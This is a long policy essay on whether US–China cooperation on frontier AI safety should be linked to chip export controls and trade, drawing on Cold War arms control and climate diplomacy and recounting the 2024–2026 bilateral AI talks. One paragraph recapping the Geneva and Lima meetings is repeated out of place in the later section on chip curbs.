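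Losing two agreements at once may also do more or less harm than the sum of losing each separately. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that linking deters cheating more strongly when issues are substitutes and less strongly when they are complements. Two export markets are substitutes because a country that loses one can rely on the other, so losing both hurts more than the two separate losses added together. Chips and the specialized software that runs on them are complements, so a country that has already lost the chips is hurt little by losing the software too. For complements, the paper suggests that a government may do better to hand each issue to a different independent agency.

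### Evidence from alliances and Nixon's trade disputes

Many scholars claimed that linkage helps states reach agreement, but for a long time their evidence was little more than case studies. Signed treaties alone cannot be used to test this claim because they leave out failed negotiations. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, therefore collected data on failed European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 and combined them with an existing database of alliance treaties. He then matched negotiations in which a state offered trade concessions with similar ones in which no state did.

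According to Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, the offers raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

Poast also used buffer states, which lie between two countries that have recently fought each other, to test whether linked agreements last. In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013), he calls them a "hard case" because they are so prone to invasion that other states hesitate to commit to defending them. According to the dissertation, buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than those in other alliances. They also faced fewer attacks by third parties and fewer opportunistic violations by their allies.

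These results are the best direct evidence on linkage, but they apply poorly to AI. Matching can account only for differences that a researcher has measured, and governments may have offered trade mainly where they already expected to succeed. More importantly, Poast studied countries trying to become allies, which benefit when trade makes their partners richer and stronger. Trade between rivals strengthens the state that each is worried about, so a trade concession that helped to secure an alliance in 1890 might deter the United States or China from an agreement today.

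Musgrave asks why leaders link some issues and refuse to link others. In his model, a president proposes a policy, and Congress or a foreign government can veto it. Suppose that on each of two issues, the foreign government wants a policy of 0, Congress wants 1 and the president wants 0.5. Policy is currently 0.75 on the first issue and 0.25 on the second. Congress would veto a cut in the first, and the foreign government would veto a rise in the second. But a package that sets both at 0.5 is closer overall to what each of them wants, so both accept it and the president gets the desired policy on both issues.

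The same control over the agenda lets a president keep issues apart. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea also threatened the American textile industry, and the United States had similar leverage over them. Yet Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, resisted every attempt to link security to textiles in dealing with them. Musgrave concludes that a leader's independence may matter more for resisting linkage than for forcing it.

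That conclusion is useful for AI, where legislators, chip companies and rival ministries all have demands they want to attach to a safety agreement. A leader who can't refuse them will have to negotiate over those demands too. But Musgrave draws on a few cases, most of them between the United States and weaker governments to which it could make take-it-or-leave-it offers. He also assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants. Neither condition holds between Washington and Beijing, and Xi can add issues even if Trump would rather keep them out.

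### Chips for safety

The most prominent proposal to link the two AI contests is "chips for safety". In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) describes it as an exchange in which the United States eases its export controls on advanced AI chips and China commits to stronger safety measures. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says Washington should reject it in 2026, as it did in 2024.

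The case against linking chips to safety begins with China's own interests. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said were similar to his company's. A country that already sees the danger doesn't need chips as a reason to test its models. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Singer's Carnegie colleague Sheehan (2026) adds that safety is a complex, changing problem, so a government that works on it only as a "half-hearted concession" will do it badly. He says the Americans should walk away if chips are all that Chinese officials want to discuss.

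If Washington made concessions in exchange for safety measures that Beijing would have taken anyway, Beijing would have a reason to delay the next measures until Washington offered concessions for those too.

Sheehan's alternative is "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two exchange information that helps both. He would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, even with an adversary. In Oye's terms, this treats safety as a game of harmony, in which each state's best move is also good for the other and neither has a reason to cheat. That seems right for testing models and securing laboratories, but it does not fit a halt, which could leave a state worse off if its rival kept advancing. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

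MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want to keep chip controls separate from safety talks, and they apply this rule to both governments. They argue that the United States should not trade chips for Chinese restraint or use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. They give the example of open-source models. China has built much of its strategy on these models, so Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as another form of export control.

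Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter controls but says that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". Xiao's advice to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue implies that he is less sure cooperation would survive them. Even if McGuire is right that cooperation remains in both countries' interests, Beijing can link the issues without Washington's consent by refusing to meet.

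### The case for easing the controls

Some arguments for selling China more chips have little to do with safety talks. Alasdair Phillips-Robins argues in AI Frontiers that export rules should keep America ahead in total computing power, whereas the current rules try to keep China's chips a generation behind. A limit on total computing power could allow some sales of better chips. It would also give negotiators a quantity they could raise or lower in response to what China did.

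A second argument is that the controls are losing their value as a bargaining chip. According to Asia Times (2026), the consensus in China is that more curbs will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. If so, an offer to loosen the controls will be worth less to Beijing every year, and Washington should trade them while it can still get something in return. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* similarly predicts that China will develop advanced AI whatever the United States does, and argues that Trump's fondness for deals could create unexpected openings for cooperation on shared risks.

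Opponents answer that the controls protect the most important US advantage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* (2025) calls access to the most advanced hardware America's "one undeniable advantage" and says the country has nearly 75% of the world's AI supercomputing resources. It also considers this lead fragile, because most of the computing capacity that AI will use in the 2030s has yet to be built. On this view, selling the chips now could determine which country leads in AI as that capacity is built.

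The enforcement example shows a more specific weakness in trading chips for safety, which is that the chips could make restraint harder. Suppose the trade agreement with a G of 2 and an L of 5 covers chip sales. Linking it to frontier restraint works as long as the chips don't affect what a state could gain at the frontier, because the combined loss from cheating is 8 and the combined gain is 7. But chips are what a state would use to cheat. If buying them raised China's gain from a forbidden training run from 5 to 7, the combined gain would be 9 and the whole arrangement would fail.

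Dependence could offset this. If Chinese companies came to rely on American chips, China would lose more when the sales stopped. If that loss rose from 5 to 7, the total loss would be 10, enough to deter a gain of 9. Oye argues more generally that a country that specializes makes its promise to cooperate more believable, because it has more to lose, but also makes itself easier to exploit. The risk of exploitation gives Beijing a good reason to keep developing its own chips while buying American ones, which would leave the United States with little of the leverage it had hoped to gain.

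Another difficulty is that China could drop a safety commitment in a day, while chips that had already arrived would keep working for years. Oye suggests dividing large exchanges into small ones, as when a buyer and seller split a $30 billion oil deal into a series of payments and deliveries. The United States could release chips in batches, each after inspectors had confirmed the previous safety step. The threat to withhold the next batch would be credible because carrying it out would do the United States little harm and could be reversed. But this requires safety steps that inspectors can confirm, and the available methods are much better for checking the size of a few large training runs than the quality of a company's safety testing.

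### The Chinese objection

Many Chinese commentators see talks that exclude chips as one-sided. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted in July that the September talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". He said that China really cares about access to technology and looser export controls, and that the United States would not compromise on either. He also suspected Washington of promoting global rules that would leave other countries at a permanent disadvantage.

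*MAD problem* reports a related worry that American laboratories use talk of safety to control how the technology develops. It cites Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at Carnegie, who says Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan for much the same reason.

Whether the objection is fair depends on what China is asked to do. Testing a model for the ability to design pathogens protects Chinese cities as well as American ones, so Beijing gives up nothing by agreeing and has no claim to a concession. But Chinese companies would lose customers and influence under a limit on open-source models, or under a halt that froze China behind the United States. If Washington asked for either while keeping its chip controls, China would bear most of the burden, and its negotiators could reasonably ask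 for something in return.

Offering China chips in exchange for a halt is awkward because chips support the AI development that the halt is meant to stop. Lower tariffs or better market access for ordinary goods would give China a reason to keep the agreement without adding much to its ability to break it. But those concessions would tie the halt to ordinary trade, so the next tariff dispute could bring down the safety agreement too.

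## How earlier rivals kept shared dangers apart from competition, and when they failed

Tariffs are one of several things that can bring down an agreement about a shared danger. Since 1960, a lost spy plane, three invasions and a politician's trip to Taiwan have interrupted nuclear or climate talks between rival powers. Some agreements still lasted for decades. Comparing these cases means asking what danger the rivals shared, what they kept competing over, what shock tested the arrangement and what survived it.

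### The 1963 test ban

The shared danger was radioactive fallout, which contaminated food no matter which country had set off the bomb. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. They cite a US government study, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

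Both superpowers were competing to build better warheads and needed tests to do so, so a ban on all tests would have slowed the arms race as well as reduced fallout. But instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. At the start of the 1960s, American officials asked for about 20 visits a year, and by 1963 President John F. Kennedy would accept five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and then withdrew the offer.

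Both governments expected these visits to reveal more than earthquake data. President Dwight Eisenhower had hoped that inspections would open Soviet society to outside observers. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Two shocks set the test-ban talks back. Hopes for a deal at a Paris summit in May 1960 ended when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Moscow broke a testing moratorium that had lasted nearly three years. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 instead made both governments more eager to agree, perhaps because it left them afraid of the same thing.

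In July 1963, Khrushchev accepted a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water because it would avoid the question of inspections (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). He had turned down an atmospheric ban in 1961, when his forces had just resumed testing. Moscow also tried to attach a non-aggression pact between East and West, but the American and British negotiators supported it only in words. The negotiators finished the treaty in ten days.

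Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Moving the tests underground let each state keep most of the competitive benefit of testing while giving up the atmospheric tests that harmed both. Underground testing was more expensive, but it continued for three decades, and the treaty outlasted the Soviet Union.

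The treaty also survived breaches. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, and American officials considered some Soviet leaks technical violations. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both superpowers public criticism. Parties to an AI agreement might need similar discretion if it produced frequent false alarms.

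But the ban did little to slow the arms race. Kimball and Boese think it even weakened pressure for a complete ban, because it ended the part of the race that the public could see and most disliked. A narrow AI agreement that stopped the most alarming incidents could likewise make governments less willing to deal with larger risks.

### Nixon, Kissinger and the arms talks

A Soviet invasion delayed the next American attempt to limit nuclear weapons. In July 1968, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the superpowers would discuss limits on their long-range nuclear forces. In August, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not begin until November 1969, under Nixon.

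President Nixon deliberately linked arms talks with the Soviet Union to other disputes between the two countries. At a 1969 news conference, which The American Presidency Project reproduces, he said he wanted the talks to take place at a time and in a way that would promote progress on political problems such as the Middle East. The two countries shared the danger of a nuclear war that neither could survive, while competing in places from Vietnam to Berlin.

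Garrity and Mahan use Nixon's secret recordings in *Nixon and Arms Control* to show how he and Kissinger tied arms control to other issues in 1971. Moscow wanted an agreement on the status of Berlin, and Kissinger was prepared to hold up the Berlin talks until the Soviets made concessions on arms, even at the risk of bringing down the West German government. He also told Nixon that if the Soviets gave nothing on SALT, "we will just stonewall on the rest". The new American opening to China added to the pressure on Moscow.

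A second link, within the arms talks, tied limits on missile defenses to limits on missiles. The Soviets wanted to limit only the defenses, which would have left them free to keep building missiles. Nixon insisted on limiting both, and the Soviets accepted this in 1971. The final package combined a permanent treaty on missile defenses with a five-year freeze on some offensive weapons. In Haas's terms, this link was substantive because each side's need for missiles depended on the other's defenses, while the link to Berlin was mostly tactical.

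The test came in the spring of 1972, when North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union supported, launched a large offensive. According to the Nixon Foundation (2018), Nixon intended to cancel the planned Moscow summit unless the war went better by May 15 or the Soviets promised to help end it. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, thought Moscow had "great stakes in the Summit". The United States bombed North Vietnam and mined its main harbor, but the summit went ahead in May, and the two leaders signed the arms agreements.

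The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, did more than Nixon to keep the issues apart. He said that canceling the summit "would only help China". Nixon got his arms agreements but not an end to the war. The episode is therefore weak evidence that linkage gives a government leverage over unrelated conflicts, and better evidence that a rival will overlook a great deal to get an agreement it badly wants.

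### How SALT II lasted without ratification

President Jimmy Carter sent a second agreement, SALT II, to the Senate in June 1979. It would have required the Soviet Union to give up about 270 missile launchers and bombers, while the United States was already below the limits. In December, Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan. On January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate, although the White House (1980) said he still considered the treaty in the national security interest.

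The invasion of Afghanistan may not have been the only reason Carter put off the Senate vote. A newspaper report from that month, preserved by the CIA, says informal polls of uncommitted senators had shown a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan, then running for president, said the invasion had given Carter a convenient way to avoid losing the vote. Supporters of an agreement who lack the votes can use a crisis as a reason to drop it, just as critics can.

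The limits lasted longer than the treaty would have. Carter said in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Reagan had criticized the SALT agreements during his campaign, but in May 1982 he promised, in a statement quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, to do nothing to undercut them if Moscow showed equal restraint. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both countries honored the terms until 1986, a year after the treaty would have ended. That account is somewhat generous, because the Reagan administration accused Moscow of several violations.

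This was possible because each side could watch the other with its own satellites, so neither needed a ratified treaty that would let it send inspectors. A side that abandoned the limits would also have freed its rival to build more.

### New START from Crimea to expiry

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It relied partly on inspectors, who visited missile and bomber bases up to 18 times a year.

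New START's first major test came in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine and Western governments responded with sanctions. The treaty was almost unaffected. American and Russian inspectors kept visiting each other's bases, and both countries met the treaty's limits on schedule in 2018. In February 2021, two weeks after Joe Biden became president, they extended the treaty for five years.

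Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did much more damage. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to restart them. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He objected to American requests to inspect nuclear bases while the West was helping Ukraine, which had attacked Russian bomber bases with drones. Russia now saw inspections that both sides had tolerated for years as help for a wartime enemy. But it said it would stay within the treaty's limits, so the suspension cut off information without ending the restraint.

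In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but Washington never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that negotiators had discussed a possible understanding to observe the limits for at least six months, on the sidelines of talks about Ukraine. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called an informal extension "hard to imagine", according to Fortune (2026).

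Besides the war, a new treaty faced an obstacle in the Trump administration's wish to include China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, neither of which New START covered. China refused to join, saying that the United States and Russia should cut their far larger arsenals first. Trump's first administration had also tried to bring China in, and failed in 2020. An agreement between two rivals can therefore fail because one of them starts to worry about a third, much as state C undid the stag hunt between A and B.

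Moscow has also made arms control talks depend on the wider relationship. In June 2026, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that a full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy toward Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Рябков*, 2026). By late September, Peskov was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

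On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nuclear war should never be fought, according to *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). The declaration also included a promise of dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or among the three powers, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026) thought China had done well to avoid committing to three-way negotiations. All three leaders could endorse the shared interest because doing so did not limit their arsenals.

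### An oasis in the desert

The United States' most explicit attempt to keep a shared danger separate from competition was with China, over climate change. In January 2021, John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, called climate a "standalone issue" that Washington would not trade for concessions on anything else. Meanwhile, the two countries were competing over trade, technology, Taiwan and the clean energy industry itself.

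That September, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejected the idea. He told Kerry that the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. The two governments still issued a joint declaration at the Glasgow climate conference in November.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by canceling or suspending eight kinds of cooperation with the United States, including climate talks and several military channels. It suspended the climate talks even though the danger was visible at home, where it was having the most severe heatwave it had recorded since 1961.

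The talks resumed fairly quickly, after Biden and Xi agreed to restart them when they met in Bali in November 2022. Kerry went to Beijing the following July, and in November 2023 the two countries issued another joint statement and set up a working group. Meanwhile, China installed a record amount of solar power in 2022 and more than twice as much in 2023. It had its own reasons to do so, including energy security and exports, and didn't need American persuasion. This kind of independent action is close to Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel".

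The change of government in the United States did more lasting harm to climate cooperation than the dispute over Taiwan did. In January 2025 Trump ordered the country out of the Paris climate agreement, and the US government largely lost interest in climate change.

Nuclear talks with China were even more fragile. Senior officials met in Washington in November 2023 for a rare discussion of nuclear weapons, but Liang writes that the dialogue was "not sustained". In July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it had halted consultations on arms control and nonproliferation because of continued American arms sales to Taiwan. The US State Department complained that China was copying Russia by refusing to discuss arms control while it had other disagreements with the United States.

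Disputes over Taiwan could still disrupt the two governments' talks on other issues. In February 2026, Beijing privately warned that a possible $20 billion arms sale to the island could derail Trump's planned visit to China, according to a Financial Times report that Liang cites.

### What the survivors had in common

| Case | Shared danger | Competition beside it | Main shock | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
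| Test ban | Fallout | Better warheads | U-2 and Berlin crises | A ban on open-air tests, but no complete ban |
| SALT I | Nuclear war | Vietnam, Berlin | North Vietnam's 1972 offensive | Both agreements |
| SALT II | Nuclear war | Afghanistan, new missiles | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Most limits until 1986, without ratification |
| New START | Nuclear war | Ukraine, new weapons | Crimea in 2014, full invasion in 2022 | Everything after Crimea; after 2023, the limits without inspections |
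| US–China climate talks | Global warming | Trade, clean energy, Taiwan | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Talks resumed after a few months |
| US–China nuclear talks | Nuclear war | China's nuclear build-up, Taiwan | US arms sales to Taiwan | No regular talks |

In these cases, shocks stopped negotiations, ratification and meetings more often than they ended limits already in force. A state that abandons a limit on missiles has a lot to lose, because it has to expect its rival to abandon the limit too. But cancelling a meeting lets a state show its anger without danger, and the meeting can be restored later. This makes talks that aren't tied to limits tempting to cancel in a dispute about something else.

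Alternatively, rivals may sign agreements only when both badly want the limits, in which case they keep to the limits because of that interest and signing adds little. The history of SALT II slightly favors the explanation that signing itself helps, since the limits lasted under Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against them.

Some meetings did last, including those of the Group of Scientific Experts, which Daley mentions. The group spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments agreed on a complete test ban in 1996. Because it was technical and included many countries, two members that quarreled had little reason to leave.

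Limits also tended to hold better when a state could check them from outside its rival's territory. Distant stations could detect open-air tests, and satellites could photograph missile silos. New START's inspections were the first part of the treaty to fail because they required Russia to let Americans onto its bases. The anti-satellite talks, which also failed, concerned limits that were hard to check from outside. But even limits that are easy to check can lapse, as New START's did when the treaty expired.

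The durable agreements tended to leave the main competition alone. The test ban left room for new warheads, and SALT II would have required no American cuts. Such agreements may last because they do little. The test ban is the best counterexample, since it greatly reduced fallout without restraining the arms race. Its success depended on the rivals being able to reduce the danger without giving up the military advantage they wanted.

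The effect of leaders' protection is harder to judge. Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged secret messages before the 1963 talks, Nixon hid his most important negotiations from his own secretary of state, and Biden and Xi restarted the climate talks in person. These cases fit Musgrave's argument that presidents need independence to resist linkage. But leaders also personally approved most of the suspensions, and when an agreement survives, it is easy to credit their protection in hindsight.

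Six cases can't show which of these features matters most. Four of them involve Washington and Moscow, and each arms treaty built on the one before, so the cases aren't independent. All six are also well known because something dramatic happened to them. A fairer sample would also include quiet cooperation that nobody disrupted and proposals that never reached negotiation.

### Where frontier AI differs

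The test ban worked because the superpowers could move their nuclear tests underground, where they were safer, and continue testing. Developers have no equally reliable place to test a frontier model, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. If laboratories could build test environments that contained the most capable systems, governments might agree to require them and still compete. That would reduce the danger from tests but not from models that companies had already released.

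During the SALT talks, each side could already destroy the other, and a few more missiles would not have changed that. Daley argues that accepting parity and mutual vulnerability helped support some arms agreements, and that an AI race that could give one side a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis. If Fearon is right that AI will not overcome nuclear deterrence, the two cases are somewhat more alike.

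New START counted missiles and bombers that belonged to governments. According to the research Hatz reviews, AI is digital and hard to detect, and private developers do much of the work. An AI treaty would have to bind companies that have their own interests and could move some of their work abroad. Experts also disagree about AI's risks, whereas leaders in Moscow and Washington already agreed that hydrogen bombs were dangerous.

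Hatz also describes Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that help with more complex technologies required closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. By that reasoning, Washington and Beijing could share a warning about an incident much more easily than a method for controlling a frontier model.

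The comparison with climate talks is less reassuring for frontier AI because a pause in talks could matter more. Greenhouse gases build up over decades, so the months without talks in 2022 had little effect on the climate. A pause of the same length in talks about frontier AI could last a whole generation of models.

The largest difference between the nuclear test ban and a halt to frontier AI is commercial. Atmospheric tests brought in no revenue, and the weapons laboratories depended on government money, so Kennedy could offer them more funding in exchange for accepting the ban. A president who wanted to halt frontier AI could not easily compensate the companies, because their sales and computing commitments are so large.

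Climate policy also affects profitable industries, and oil companies have resisted it for decades. But clean energy let China profit from reducing the shared danger, because every solar panel it sold could replace some coal or gas. AI companies can make money from safety too, since banks and hospitals want models that behave reliably. However, the companies can spend that revenue on training more capable models.

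## The US–China talks on advanced AI from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials began formal talks on the dangers of AI in 2024, while their governments were in dispute over chips, Taiwan and trade. Several shocks from that competition have affected the talks since then, so the talks are the closest thing to a direct test of whether the two rivals can separate military and economic competition from the shared risks of frontier AI.

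### Geneva and Lima

At the first official meeting, in Geneva on May 14, 2024, the United States mainly wanted to discuss the shared risks of advanced AI, while China mainly wanted to discuss the competition. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, which also complained about China's misuse of AI. A Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, which protested against US restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

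When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This had been official US policy since 2022, so the United States gave up nothing, and it is hard to see what advantage China gave up. Neither government could check whether the other was complying. Xi endorsed the principle only four months after his government had halted arms control consultations.

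### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks when Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. Bessent told CNBC during the visit that the two countries would set up a safety protocol. He said they could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* adds that he did not expect any talks if China were ahead. He planned to build American practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world".

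These remarks make the safety talks depend on who is ahead in the competition. If Washington will talk only while it leads, a Chinese advance could end the dialogue without any dispute about safety. Beijing may have the opposite preference and be cautious about talks while the United States leads, since Tong Zhao describes Chinese strategists as wary of agreements with a technologically superior rival.

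Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, perhaps partly because the Treasury was already working with the 11 largest US banks to fix weaknesses that new models could exploit. The arrangement also kept chips formally outside his responsibilities. When CNBC asked about approvals for China to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, Bessent said he knew nothing about them and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department.

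Specialists disagreed about what the summit had achieved. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that both governments claimed "stability" but meant different things by it, with Washington emphasizing deals and Beijing a doctrine for the whole relationship. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future talks would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, saying that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

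Some American supporters of the talks had a competitive reason. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials thought the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is the overlap between monitoring and spying that Vaynman and Daley describe, and it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

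### AI safety inside the trade talks

On September 8, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. The talks continued, and less than two weeks later Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a meeting that covered both trade and AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI exchanges as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

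Putting AI safety in the trade channel had practical advantages because Bessent and He already met regularly and both governments wanted those meetings to continue. But the officials responsible for AI safety were also bargaining over tariffs. If the trade talks broke down, the safety talks would lose their meetings and senior negotiators, even if nobody had meant to link the two.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on September 23–25. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't imply a focus on systems far beyond human ability.

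The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council calling it an "AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would happen "by" November, and the State Council said "in" November.

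A more important gap is that the White House fact sheet does not define an "incident", as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. It is unclear whether these would include an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, which did no known damage to either state.

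Almost immediately, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". China's public response was more positive. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) and Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) both report that Beijing supports continuing the talks.

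The fullest public account of what Chinese negotiators wanted next comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it reported that a person involved in the Chinese negotiations said time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. It suggested three:

- Deciding which risks count as major and which model behavior counts as a serious loss of control.
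- Setting rules for alerts, including which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report.
- Involving more countries in discussions of AI, with full participation by China.

The second item would turn a telephone line into an obligation. The third is close to what Kratsios ruled out. Yuyuan Tantian also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought California could try cooperation before the slower federal government did. California is home to most of the leading American AI companies, but it can't make commitments for the United States.

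The September summit also produced a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The memorandum might help in the kind of crisis Xiao fears, in which one government mistakes an AI failure for an attack. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that there were no major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability outlast the leaders' personal diplomacy.

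### Chip curbs and the Nvidia scandal

The next summit was in Shenzhen on November 19, during a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. US officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials objected to US restrictions on China's AI industry. The talks produced no joint statement. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments reached this agreement on a shared risk while US export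 controls on advanced chips remained in place.

The Huang scandal strengthened the case in Washington for tighter controls, although it had nothing to do with AI safety. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes several measures in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. One would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, another would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and a third would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, called for a "complete ban" on selling advanced chips to the country.

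On November 16, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Xiao had advised against almost exactly this timing. The new measures covered chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies can rent computing power they are not allowed to buy.

Commentators disagreed about whether the safety talks would survive. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote that the scandal was "extinguishing already faint hopes for cooperation on that front". MacCarthy expected them to continue. He pointed to a new report from a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international group affiliated with China's internet regulator, that discusses AI risks in terms familiar to Western researchers. If Chinese officials think in the same terms, the two sides at least have a common subject, which they lacked in Geneva.

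### What happened in Shenzhen

The summit went ahead on warm terms. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Bessent later said the allegations about Huang had not come up in the leaders' meeting.

The Chinese account of the meeting contains little about AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article doesn't mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. Both versions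 report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

The main evidence for the understanding on military AI is therefore Bessent's description of it the next day. AsiaOne reports that he described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

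A rule about any military decision would cover a drone that picks its own target after losing its radio link, as some Ukrainian drones are built to do. A rule about only major operations would not cover that drone, and would restrict almost nothing that the US or Chinese military is known to do today. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the principle will work.

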